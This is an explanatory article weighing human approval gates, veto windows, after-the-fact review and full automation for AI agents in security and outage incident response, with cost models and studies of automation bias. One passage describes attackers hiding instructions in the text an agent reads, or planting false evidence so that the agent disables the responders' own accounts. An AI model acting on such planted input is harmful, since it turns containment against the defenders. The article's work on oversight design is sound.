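# Human approval versus full automation in AI-driven incident response

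## Incident response by AI and the places a person can hold in it

Incident response is the work of detecting, investigating and containing a cyberattack or a computer service failure, then repairing the damage. For most of its history, people made the decisions, while software gathered records and ran fixed routines. AI agents, programs that use a large language model to query systems and issue commands, can now investigate an incident from start to finish. Some also act on what they find by cutting a machine off from the network, disabling an account or restarting a service. Any organization that installs such an agent has to decide whether and how its staff will oversee its actions. It can require someone to approve each action, give someone a few minutes to stop it, have someone read about it afterward, or let it happen without anyone looking.

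### Two kinds of incident

The word "incident" has a narrower meaning in security than in the running of services. A common reference for the security meaning is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login attempt or a software update. An event is a cybersecurity incident if, without lawful authority, it harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of a system, or if it breaches the law or security policy. Few events are incidents, and identifying them usually takes further analysis.

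In IT service management, an incident does not have to involve an attacker. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services, defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. The definition, which O'Reilly's *Practical IT Service Management* reproduces, also covers faults that have not yet affected anyone, such as the failure of one disk in a mirrored pair.

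Attacks go to the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches an organization's systems for attacks and responds to them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labor there. First-tier analysts sort incoming alerts, a second tier investigates the alerts the first passes on, and a third hunts for threats and does the forensic work. Outages go to on-call engineers. *Incident Management Guide* (Crume, Cepoi and colleagues) describes Google's arrangement, which follows a US system for handling wildfires and earthquakes. An incident commander coordinates the response, a communications lead keeps everyone else informed, and an operations lead works on the fault.

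The aims of the two teams can conflict. O'Reilly's *Incident Response* defines resolving an outage as reducing its impact or putting the service back as it was. A security team may have to do the reverse and take a working machine away from its user to stop an intruder. Even a correct containment action therefore causes a small outage, and a mistaken one does so with no security benefit. How bad the mistake is depends on the action's blast radius, which is the number of machines, services or users it would harm if it were wrong.

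### A login at 2 a.m.

Suppose a payroll clerk's laptop picks up a password-stealing program one afternoon. At 2:00 the next morning, someone in another country logs in to the clerk's account with the stolen password.

Detection comes first. Most SOCs run a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), it collects log records from across a network and compares them with a baseline of normal activity. The clerk has never logged in from that country or at that hour, so the platform raises an alert at 2:01.

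The next step is alert triage, the decision whether to close an alert as harmless or escalate it for further work. Triage is hard because almost every alert is harmless. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. At that rate, 100,000 alerts include ten linked to real attacks, and a filter that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones adds roughly a thousand false alarms. Analysts cope by skipping alerts. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

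Investigation establishes what happened and how far it has gone. In the example, an AI agent looks up the clerk's earlier logins and lists the programs that ran on the laptop. It finds that one of them read the browser's saved passwords, and that whoever logged in that night has just set the mailbox to forward its mail to an outside address. By 2:04 the agent has concluded that the login is an attack and proposed isolating the laptop and disabling the account.

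Those two steps are containment, which means stopping an attack from spreading. Nelson and colleagues advise organizations to consider letting their tools carry out some containment automatically, for instance by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network. They also advise letting incident handlers choose containment actions by hand, either instead of the automatic ones or in addition to them. Speed matters at this stage, and Eddy (2026) reports in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has pressed for faster containment.

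Remediation then repairs the fault or removes the attacker. Here someone deletes the password-stealing program, resets the password, removes the forwarding rule and gives the clerk back a working laptop and account. In an outage, remediation would be a restart, a rollback to an earlier version, or a patch.

### From playbooks to agents

Automatic containment is older than language models. About ten years ago, the research firm Gartner coined the term SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) for tools that collect data about threats and respond with little or no human help. A SOAR platform runs playbooks, which are instructions that people write in advance. A playbook for the clerk's case might disable the account and open a ticket if a login succeeds from a new country outside working hours. The playbook takes the same steps every time, so people exercise judgment only when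 they write it.

Many organizations struggled with SOAR playbooks. TechTarget's *Is SOAR dead or alive?* quotes Kevin Schmidt of Gartner, who calls the playbooks "very brittle" because they are ultimately code. He notes that they became harder to maintain after the people who understood the connections between tools left. Mohsin and colleagues write that rigid rules often fail against attack patterns that nobody anticipated. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured platform may also mistake a user's ordinary behavior for an attack and isolate the user, which disrupts the service.

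An agent works out its steps during the incident. Microsoft, which sells an agent for outages on its Azure cloud, says that the agent, unlike a script, may respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and giving it more capacity in another, depending on the evidence. By Microsoft's description, the agent gathers that evidence itself, choosing from the available tools within the access its owner has granted. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an alert at 3:47 a.m. reports that a production service is running out of memory. The agent checks the memory trend and recent software releases, retrieves a record of an earlier incident that a restart had fixed, and proposes another restart.

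People can read every rule in a playbook before it runs, whereas an agent develops its line of investigation only once an incident has begun. They can test the agent on other cases beforehand, but otherwise they can check its work only when it proposes something or later from the logs.

Playbooks remain in use, partly because they are cheap. Thomas Kinsella, co-founder of the automation company Tines, told TechTarget that there is no reason to have an AI agent respond to an alert when the team already knows which playbook it should follow. Many vendors have nonetheless relabeled their SOAR products as "AI SOC" or agentic AI, and some new products let an AI agent run the response. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports on an agent for incidents much like the clerk's, designed to contain high-confidence threats to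 Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own. For outages, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a December release from NeuBird that makes an AI agent the incident commander and calls people in when it needs their judgment. The description comes from a NeuBird executive at an event whose organizers sponsored the coverage.

### Four designs

The designs differ in what has to happen after the AI's proposal at 2:04 before the laptop is disconnected from the network. In an approval gate, the AI proposes an action and a person must approve it before it runs. In a veto window, the action runs after a set time unless a person stops it. With after-the-fact review, the AI acts at once and a person checks its actions later. Under full automation, the AI acts on a whole class of incidents and no person reviews individual actions. The times below are illustrative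 and assume the on-call analyst is asleep at home.

| Design | 2:04 a.m. | 2:14 a.m. | 2:25 a.m. | 8:30 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | AI sends the analyst a request | Intruder is still reading mail; analyst opens the request | Analyst approves; AI isolates the laptop and disables the account | Analyst starts remediation |
| Veto window of ten minutes | AI announces the action and starts a timer | Nobody has objected; AI acts | Intruder has no access; analyst may still be asleep | Analyst reads what happened and starts remediation |
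| After-the-fact review | AI acts | Intruder has no access | Intruder has no access | Analyst checks the case, then confirms or reverses the action |
| Full automation | AI acts | Intruder has no access | Intruder has no access | Clerk cannot log in and calls the help desk; no analyst opens the case |

Now suppose the login was the clerk's own, from a hotel on holiday. With an approval gate, an attentive analyst rejects the request and the clerk never learns of it. The result is the same if the analyst sleeps through the request, though with a stolen password that would leave the intruder inside all night. With a veto window, the clerk loses the account at 2:14 if nobody wakes up to object. After-the-fact review leaves the clerk without access until 8:30, and full automation does so until the complaint arrives. An analyst can re-enable the account in seconds, but that doesn't undo the delay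 if payroll was due while the clerk was locked out.

All of these exist in commercial products. Microsoft's Azure agent, for example, has an approval gate called Review mode, in which commands that only read data run freely and commands that change something wait for an administrator to press Approve or Deny. According to Microsoft, however, the buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, and the agent can send an email or post a message without asking unless the customer adds further controls.

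In an earlier version of its managed response service, the security company Rapid7 gave customers time to veto containment. Rapid7's human analysts validated the threat and started the containment, which customers could then speed up or cancel from a phone. Customers could also list in advance the critical servers and users that the service must never quarantine. Rapid7 describes one intrusion in which it gave the customer a ten-minute grace period before it began isolating a machine and disabling an account.

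After-the-fact review requires a record of automated actions and a way to undo them. Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations* says that the company's Defender security product shows every pending and completed action in a single list, and that the security team can undo an action if necessary. Defender's "full automation" setting, which Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* recommends, lets remediation run without approval. The software behaves the same way whether or not an analyst ever opens the list. The difference between after-the-fact review and full automation is whether someone routinely checks the list, so a busy team can drift from one to the other without changing a setting.

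Many systems mix these designs. A SOC may let its AI close harmless alerts alone but require it to ask before isolating a machine. In an example configuration from the security company Deepwatch, an analyst approves actions on employee workstations during business hours, and the system acts alone at night and on weekends. For executives' accounts and company servers, the system only observes, at all hours. Microsoft Defender customers can choose a semi-automatic level at which some repairs wait for approval, while a separate function, attack disruption, acts immediately. Researchers have also graded such arrangements on scales of autonomy, including a five-level scale from Mohsin and colleagues.

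Defaults matter in such mixed systems, since many customers will presumably keep them. According to an earlier version of the documentation for Microsoft's Azure agent, incident response plans started in Review mode by default. According to the current version, they start in Autonomous mode, although its table of recommendations still lists Review as the recommended mode for production incidents and security alerts.

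### Verdicts, actions and errors

A person who checks the AI at 2:04 may be checking its verdict on whether the login is an attack, or its decision to isolate the laptop and disable the account. A correct verdict can still lead to the wrong action, for example if the nightly payroll run uses the clerk's account and will fail without it. An analyst who examines only the evidence of theft will be right about the attack but will approve disabling the account, which will stop the payroll.

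The AI's verdict is a false positive if it judges harmless activity to be an attack, such as the clerk's holiday login. It is a false negative if it judges a real attack to be harmless, for example if the AI finds a holiday in the clerk's calendar, concludes that the clerk is traveling, and closes the alert while a thief reads the mail.

Psychologists who study automation distinguish two kinds of mistakes that people make when working with it. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, such as when the AI proposes disabling the vacationing clerk's account and the analyst approves. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, such as when the AI closes the thief's login as harmless and the analyst, who has the same login records on screen, never looks at them.

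These mistakes come from two tendencies, automation bias and automation complacency. Automation bias is favoring an automated system's advice over one's own checks or contrary evidence, as when an analyst accepts the AI's verdict despite a message from the clerk's manager confirming the trip. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than one should, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. It may take months to develop. For example, after the AI correctly closes several hundred alerts, the analyst stops sampling closed alerts, and the thief's login goes unnoticed among them for a week. The two tendencies overlap, and some researchers treat them as forms of one phenomenon.

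Where a team requires human approval determines which of the AI's errors a person can catch. If the AI can close alerts on its own but needs approval to isolate a system, the analyst can catch only false positives. When the AI mistakes a malicious 2 a.m. login for a harmless one, it proposes no action, so the analyst is not asked to review it.

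## When an approval step is worth its delay

An approval gate stops some of the AI's wrong actions but delays all of its right ones. Whether it is worth the delay depends on how often the AI is wrong, how much harm a wrong action does, how many wrong actions the reviewer stops, and how much damage an intruder or outage does during the delay. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes choosing between a person and a machine by expected value, the average result over many cases. The calculation uses each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, how common failures are, and the value of right and wrong decisions. The same reasoning applies to an approval gate, with a few more terms because the person reviews the machine's decisions instead of replacing it.

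### One proposed action

Suppose an AI proposes to isolate a machine or disable an account. The table lists what an organization would need to know about the proposal. The values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the proposed action is right | 0.95 |
| H | Harm if a wrong action runs | $40,000 or $400,000 |
| c | Catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops | 0.5 |
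| r | Chance that the reviewer refuses a right action | 0.02 |
| M | Cost of refusing a right action | $50,000 |
| k | Cost of each minute of delay to a right action | $200 |
| d | Delay in minutes | 10 |
| w | Cost of the review itself | $20 |

If the AI acts without waiting for approval, only its wrong actions cause losses. A fraction 1 − p of its proposals are wrong, and each wrong action causes a loss of H, so the expected loss per proposal is (1 − p)H.

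With a gate, a wrong action does harm only if the reviewer misses it. That loss falls to (1 − p)(1 − c)H, a saving of (1 − p)cH. Right actions, which were free before, now cost something. The reviewer approves most of them after a delay that costs kd, and refuses a share r of them at a cost of M each. Over all proposals this comes to p[(1 − r)kd + rM]. Each review also costs w, whatever the reviewer decides. The gate therefore pays when

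(1 − p)cH > p[(1 − r)kd + rM] + w

The left side is the harm the approval step prevents, and the right side is the harm it causes. Both sides count only actions the AI proposes, so neither includes a real attack that the AI closes as harmless.

With the invented values, the approval step costs about $2,832 per proposal. Delay accounts for $1,862 of this and mistaken refusals for $950. The reviewer's time, the part that shows up in a staffing budget, accounts for $20.

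| Action | H | c | Harm prevented per proposal | Cost of the gate | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | $40,000 | 0.5 | $1,000 | $2,832 | Acting at once |
| Hard to reverse | $400,000 | 0.5 | $10,000 | $2,832 | Approval gate |
| Hard to reverse, weaker reviewer | $400,000 | 0.136 | $2,720 | $2,832 | Acting at once, narrowly |

With the same accuracy, the AI should act alone in the first case and ask for approval in the second. The two designs break even when the harm is about $113,000.

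Even perfect reviewing would barely justify the gate for the reversible action. A reviewer who caught every wrong proposal would prevent $2,000 of harm, which is still less than the gate costs. If that reviewer also never refused a right action, the gate's cost would fall to $1,920, for a net saving of $80. For the action that is hard to reverse, the gate is worth its cost only if the catch rate, c, is at least about 0.14. A later section covers controlled trials that have measured catch rates directly.

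An approval step can be worth a long delay when the possible harm is large. In the example of the payroll clerk, the analyst took 21 minutes to wake up and approve. At $200 a minute, that delay raises the cost of the approval step to about $4,880. If a wrong action would cost $400,000, the approval step is still less expensive than full automation, and it remains so until the delay reaches about 48 minutes.

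The value of a veto window also depends on the chance that someone reads the notice before the timer runs out. Every right action still waits the full ten minutes, but a wrong one is stopped only if someone is there to veto it. If that chance is one in five, as it might be at 2 a.m., the window prevents $2,000 of harm on the $400,000 action and costs about $2,090, so acting at once would be slightly better. After-the-fact review causes no delay, but the reviewer can prevent only the harm that hasn't happened yet. That may be most of the harm when the AI has locked a clerk out of an account, and none of it when the AI has deleted the only copy of a file.

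*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar calculation for AI agents in general. It weighs the harm from an unreviewed action against the cost of reviewing it, and adds a term for errors that spread when later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones. Without that term, the best policy is to review everything or nothing. Adding it makes some review worthwhile even when a single action's expected harm is only a third of the review cost, in which case the agent should take 78% of its actions alone. When the expected harm is 80% of the review cost, that share drops to 8%. The model is conceptual, and the percentages depend on chosen parameters that were not estimated from data. In incident response, the cost of review would also have to include delay and mistaken refusals, which in the example above cost about 140 times as much as the reviewer's time.

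*The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the cost of escalation over a whole case, counting how often the agent reaches each kind of decision. This matters for approval gates because one incident may involve many proposals. If an agent asks for approval before each of six commands, a ten-minute delay could become an hour, and the person who set up the gate may have planned for only one request.

### What the formula leaves out

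The catch rate, c, is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases that the AI got wrong. These may be the difficult ones, so c can be lower than the reviewer's overall accuracy. For example, an analyst might judge 90% of all proposals correctly but only 30% of those on which the AI errs, because both rely on the same misleading log entry. For this analyst, c is 0.3. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence of such an overlap from breast-cancer screening, where lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI.

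Help from an AI can also raise a reviewer's overall accuracy while lowering c. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. This can happen if assistance makes people accept more of the AI's answers, right and wrong, since most of the answers are right. An organization that measures only how often its analysts reach the correct verdict could see improvement while its approval step catches fewer of the AI's errors.

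The benefit of an approval step shrinks as the AI improves, because there are fewer wrong actions to stop. The formula keeps c constant as this happens, but reviewers probably examine each proposal less closely when one in a thousand is wrong than when one in twenty is, partly because they get bored and partly because close checking is less worthwhile when errors are rare.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the second reason. A worker checks an AI's draft for as long as the search is worth the time. In the paper's example, finding an error that is present takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that level, a worker who knows the true error rate lets errors through at a constant 0.85%, so a better AI shortens the checks but doesn't reduce the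 errors that get through. The worker catches about 83% of errors when 5% of drafts are wrong and about 15% when 1% are, so c can fall a long way without anyone being careless.

Misplaced trust makes matters worse. If the worker in Lijo's model believes the AI's error rate is a tenth of its true rate, the worker saves about 12 minutes of clock time but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers checking figures in short briefs. Reviewers with the false belief checked seven fewer of the nine figures than those who knew the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none. The experiment had no human reviewers, who may behave differently.

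An organization has to estimate p by auditing the AI's past actions, and a short run of successes proves little. Lijo calculates that showing an error rate below 0.85% with 95% confidence takes 352 audited drafts with no errors. For the $400,000 action above, the approval step is no longer worth its delay once p exceeds about 98.5%. Showing that p is above that threshold with the same confidence would take roughly 200 audited proposals of that kind with no errors. A SOC that rarely shuts down a critical server could need years to collect that many.

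**Queues.** In the formula, d is a fixed number of minutes, which assumes that a reviewer is always free. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies queueing theory to people who review AI output. When tasks arrive at random, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time already taken. The wait also grows with the average length of a review and how much that length varies.

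Suppose a review takes five minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about the same length. If the reviewer is busy half the time, a request waits an average of five minutes and then takes five to review, which gives the ten-minute delay in the worked example. If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average delay rises to 50 minutes. The gate then costs about $10,280 per proposal, which is more than it saves even on the $400,000 action. Delays in real incidents tend to be longer than they would be if requests arrived at random, because one intruder or one failed database can set off dozens of requests at once.

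The catch rate may fall at the same time. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a minute spent on one draft delays every draft behind it, so a busy reviewer rationally lets more through unread. In one of their worked cases, when risky drafts become more common, the level of risk at which the reviewer begins to check rises from about 11% to about 33%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. During an attack, slowing the system or pausing agents adds to the delay that review already causes.

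Copies of one AI system that receive the same misleading evidence are likely to draw the same wrong conclusion within minutes, whereas two analysts who misread an alert will usually do so on different days and in different ways. If a faulty software update makes 500 healthy laptops look infected, an unsupervised agent may isolate all of them. This would probably do much more than 500 times the harm of isolating one laptop, since colleagues can cover for one person but not for an entire office. The average harm per action will therefore understate the risk. A reviewer who sees the first few requests has a chance to stop the rest, but a limit on how many machines the agent may isolate in an hour could also do this.

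Someone has to be accountable to the clerk, the customer or the regulator when an action goes wrong. An approval step records who approved each action, and an organization may value that record even where the calculation favors automation. But the record means little if the approver handled forty requests in an hour with no realistic way to check them, because the approver then takes the blame without reducing the risk.

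### Bainbridge's ironies

The formula also takes the reviewer's competence as given, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation wears that competence away. She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where operators had gone from running a process to watching a computer run it. Designers who thought operators were unreliable tried to remove them by automating as much as they could. That left operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which were often the hardest part of the job.

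Bainbridge pointed out that skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated plant may have become an inexperienced one. Operators also lose their knowledge of how the plant behaves if they don't use it and see the results. Yet they usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. The parallel in a SOC would be an analyst who has never triaged alerts without an AI and must overrule one during a serious attack. A later section covers the evidence from deployments on whether analysts are losing skills.

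A second part of the argument is that an operator who has to step in quickly decides on minimal information. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. The analyst whom the AI wakes at 2:04 has had no such preparation. The analyst can keep d small by approving within a minute, but only by relying on the AI's summary. Examining the evidence properly gives the intruder more time.

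Bainbridge's third point was about monitoring. Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. Organizations also install a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then ask the operator to check its decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task." The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the organization automated the decision because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why human judgment should determine which decisions to accept.

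The last point applies to approval gates only in part. Each request interrupts the reviewer and requires an answer, so nobody has to watch a quiet screen. A gate can also hold a machine's decision until a person has understood it, which was not possible in a plant where the process kept moving. And an analyst may have information that the AI doesn't, for example that the clerk mentioned a holiday over lunch. The problem of rare errors applies more fully to gates, as does the difficulty of judging a system that has processed far more of the evidence than its reviewer.

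Bainbridge held that failures that develop within seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. For slower failures, she recommended that operators practice regularly, such as by taking manual control for a short period in each shift or working on a simulator. The most successful automation might require the most spending on operator training because it needs people least often. An organization that justifies its AI agent by the reduction in analysts should include the cost of training those who remain.

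### Automating some stages and not others

For most incidents, it is better to choose between human and machine separately for each part of the response. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer can automate each of these to a different degree. In the clerk's case, the AI might collect all the login records by itself, do most of the analysis, and suggest disabling the account, while an analyst makes the decision and software carries it out. An organization could instead have people investigate while a fixed rule blocks any login from a listed address.

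For decisions, the three researchers used a ten-level scale that Sheridan had helped develop in the 1970s. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, which is an approval gate. At the sixth, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At the seventh, it acts and then informs the person, as after-the-fact review requires. The top three levels range from informing the person only on request to ignoring people altogether.

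Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed choosing a level of automation for each stage by looking first at its effect on the people involved, including their workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then at how reliable the automation is and how serious its errors would be. They were more willing to heavily automate information gathering and analysis than risky decisions, except in emergencies when a person could not respond in time.

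The staged view shows a weakness in gates that the cost formula does not capture. The reviewer usually depends on an AI that has already handled the first two stages. If the agent never queried the travel calendar, the approval request will not mention the clerk's holiday, and the case for disabling the account will look sound to the analyst. Human approval at the third stage therefore gives little protection against errors at the first unless the reviewer can check the records independently.

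Jamieson and Skraaning agree with an earlier critic that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that researchers should study realistic working conditions instead of constrained laboratory tasks. The four stages are still useful for describing where a product hands over to a person, but they are a weaker guide to how well that person will perform.

The AI's reliability is also better understood at some stages than at others. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on agents that run networks and cloud services in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*. They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information and diagnose faults, and much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act without a person. An organization may therefore have a fair estimate of how often an agent's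 verdicts are right but almost no estimate of how often its actions are right, which the formula requires. The review proposes tying each level of autonomy to specific permitted tools, required evidence and checks that the agent cannot bypass, such as an automatic test of the change on a small part of the system and a prepared way to undo it. These checks reduce H without adding work for a reviewer.

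### The case for speed and the case for judgment

The case for speed is strongest when an attack will be over before a reviewer can answer. The worked example assumed that each minute of delay cost $200, but damage rarely accumulates so evenly. An intruder may spend hours exploring and then encrypt every file server in a few minutes. Approval after that achieves nothing, so the approval step has the same effect as rejecting every correct action. With the example's invented values, the step's cost rises from $2,832 to about $47,500 per proposal, far more than the $10,000 of harm that it prevents on even the riskier action. Better judgment by the reviewer would not change this. Bainbridge makes the same argument about failures that develop within seconds.

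Several security commentators argue that human-led defense may be too slow. *Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that defenders can find and repair threats at machine speed. *Assume Autonomy* (Ferguson, 2026) starts from the possibility that AI-driven attacks will outrun human defenses. *AI expert warns 'machine-speed' cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports a milder view from the AI security specialist Yagub Rahimov, who expects human-led defenses to struggle against coordinated swarms of AI agents but sees no reason to panic. A later section gives data on how fast attacks actually move.

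Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, disputes that AI has made speed a new problem. Writing as MalwareTech (2026) in *Machine Speed is a lie*, he points out that self-spreading attacks date back to the Morris worm of 1988, and argues that the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks are well known and don't require AI. This is a good objection to buying an AI agent on the grounds that attackers have one, but a weaker objection to automatic response, because nobody could approve actions quickly enough to keep up with a worm in 1988 or 2017 either. If Hutchins is right, organizations should spend first on prevention, and fixed rules that people have reviewed in advance could handle many of the remaining fast attacks.

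The case for human judgment rests on doubt about p, the AI's accuracy. The formula assumes that p is stable and can be estimated from past cases, but in security an attacker is trying to change it. The threats Bilal and colleagues list for such systems include instructions hidden in the text an agent reads and tampering with the operational records it relies on. An attacker who can plant false evidence might get an agent to disable the accounts of the people responding to the attack. An agent that was right in 95% of last year's incidents could then be wrong in nearly all of today's. A human reviewer might catch the error by phoning an account's owner or recognizing that the whole security team is unlikely to have turned malicious at once.

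In SecurityWeek's *Why We Can’t Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*, Steve Durbin, chief executive of the Information Security Forum, recommends making human approval the default for any AI that can act on an organization's systems or data. He argues that few organizations can vouch for all the data their AI consumes. An autonomous system acts on that data and then uses its own output for the next decision, so removing people creates "a single point of systemic failure." He also notes that people do the rebuilding after a major breach.

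Durbin nevertheless accepts automated containment in the first seconds of an attack, provided that the system keeps records and hands over to a person when its confidence drops or the stakes get too high. In *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don't Leverage AI are "Doomed to Fail"*, Palmer (2026) reports a similar view from Joe Slowik of the company Dataminr, who holds that cyber defense still needs people but that refusing to use AI is no longer an option. There is little disagreement about automatically isolating an employee's laptop that a technician can reconnect in a minute.

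The choice is hardest when the attack is fast and the response could itself be a disaster, such as when ransomware is spreading toward a hospital's patient-record server. Waiting ten minutes for approval may lose the records, but disconnecting the server by mistake may leave doctors without them during an operation. A hospital that already depends on such a system can't follow Bainbridge's advice not to build one, but it can prepare a narrower action in advance, such as blocking only the network route the ransomware is using, so that doctors keep their access. This lowers H enough for the AI to act at once, while a person decides whether to disconnect the server.

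## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that people would be poor monitors of machines that rarely fail. Psychologists later tested this in simulated cockpits, radar rooms and control rooms by deliberately making an automated aid fail and counting how many failures people caught. These experiments provided early measurements of the catch rate, on which the value of an approval step depends.

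### An early null result

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to give air traffic controllers software that would warn them of possible conflicts between aircraft. Its planners accepted that the software would miss some conflicts and that controllers would have to catch them. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) tested whether people who had such software would stop looking for conflicts themselves.

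In one experiment, forty university students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant repeatedly comparing the numbers beside them. For half of the students, a computer aid flagged these pairs. The experimenters told these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching them was an important part of the job. The aid failed twice, once in the first half hour and once near the end.

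The students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed, and the students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to miss more of them, especially late in the session. The aid slowed people down at first. Aided students took 28.2 seconds on average to notice its first failure, compared with 14.1 seconds for the unaided group. By the end, the difference was about two seconds, mainly because the unaided students had become slower.

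One explanation Thackray and Touchstone offered was that the students took their backup role seriously. They cautioned that they could not tell from a two-hour session what would happen over a career spent with software that almost never fails. The design may also have helped the students stay alert, because both groups had to look for altitude readings that had turned into three Xs. The aid did not flag these, so even the aided students had a reason to keep scanning the numbers. With only two failures per person, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

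### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave forty participants three tasks. In four half-hour sessions on a personal computer flight simulation, participants steered with a joystick to stay on a moving target and managed the fuel supply. The third task, watching the engine gauges for malfunctions, was automated, and participants had to step in only when the automation missed one.

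For some participants, the routine's reliability was constant, at either about 88% of malfunctions detected or slightly more than half. For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. Participants caught 33% of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

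People with no other task read the gauges almost perfectly, so the gauges were evidently easy enough to read. Participants missed failures when they had other work and the automation behaved consistently. This may also explain the 1989 null result, since the radar students had no separate manual task.

The less reliable automation gave the better combined result. Automation that alternates between the two reliability levels misses nearly 30% of malfunctions, but people catch 82% of those, so only about 5% go undetected. The more reliable automation misses 12%, and about 8% go undetected, assuming that the average human detection rate of 33% also holds for that routine on its own. The combined result was better only because people put more effort into monitoring the less reliable automation, so an organization that buys an AI agent to save that effort cannot count on the same result.

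Failures were still common in this experiment, but Robert Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) gave participants just one to find. Only about half of those handling several tasks noticed it. In a driving simulator study by Dick de Waard and colleagues (1999), a car merged in front of drivers traveling under automatic control, and the automation failed to respond. Roughly half of the drivers did not take over.

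Later driving research also links competing tasks to reduced awareness. The 2014 review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* compared cruise control that keeps a safe distance with automation that also steers. With either system, drivers who took up other activities knew less about what was happening around them than drivers in manual control. The findings are less consistent for cars that automate only part of the driving. According to Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), some earlier studies found many more glances away from the road, while others did not.

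Automation that people monitor badly can still be useful if it is right often enough. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) pooled results from 20 studies of automation that diagnoses or detects problems, and estimated that people do worse with such an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. That figure is hard to apply to alert triage. In the large SOC described earlier, only about 0.01% of alerts were linked to a real attack, so a program that closed every alert would be right about 99.99% of the time but miss every attack. An organization would have to measure a triage agent's reliability separately for attacks and for harmless activity before comparing it with the threshold.

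### Following a wrong instruction

In the gauge and radar experiments the automation failed by staying silent. An approval gate also exposes people to the opposite failure, in which the automation proposes something wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both in an experiment that they published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*

In one experiment, 80 students flew a simplified simulator. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button each time their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and pressed another when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid was not. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

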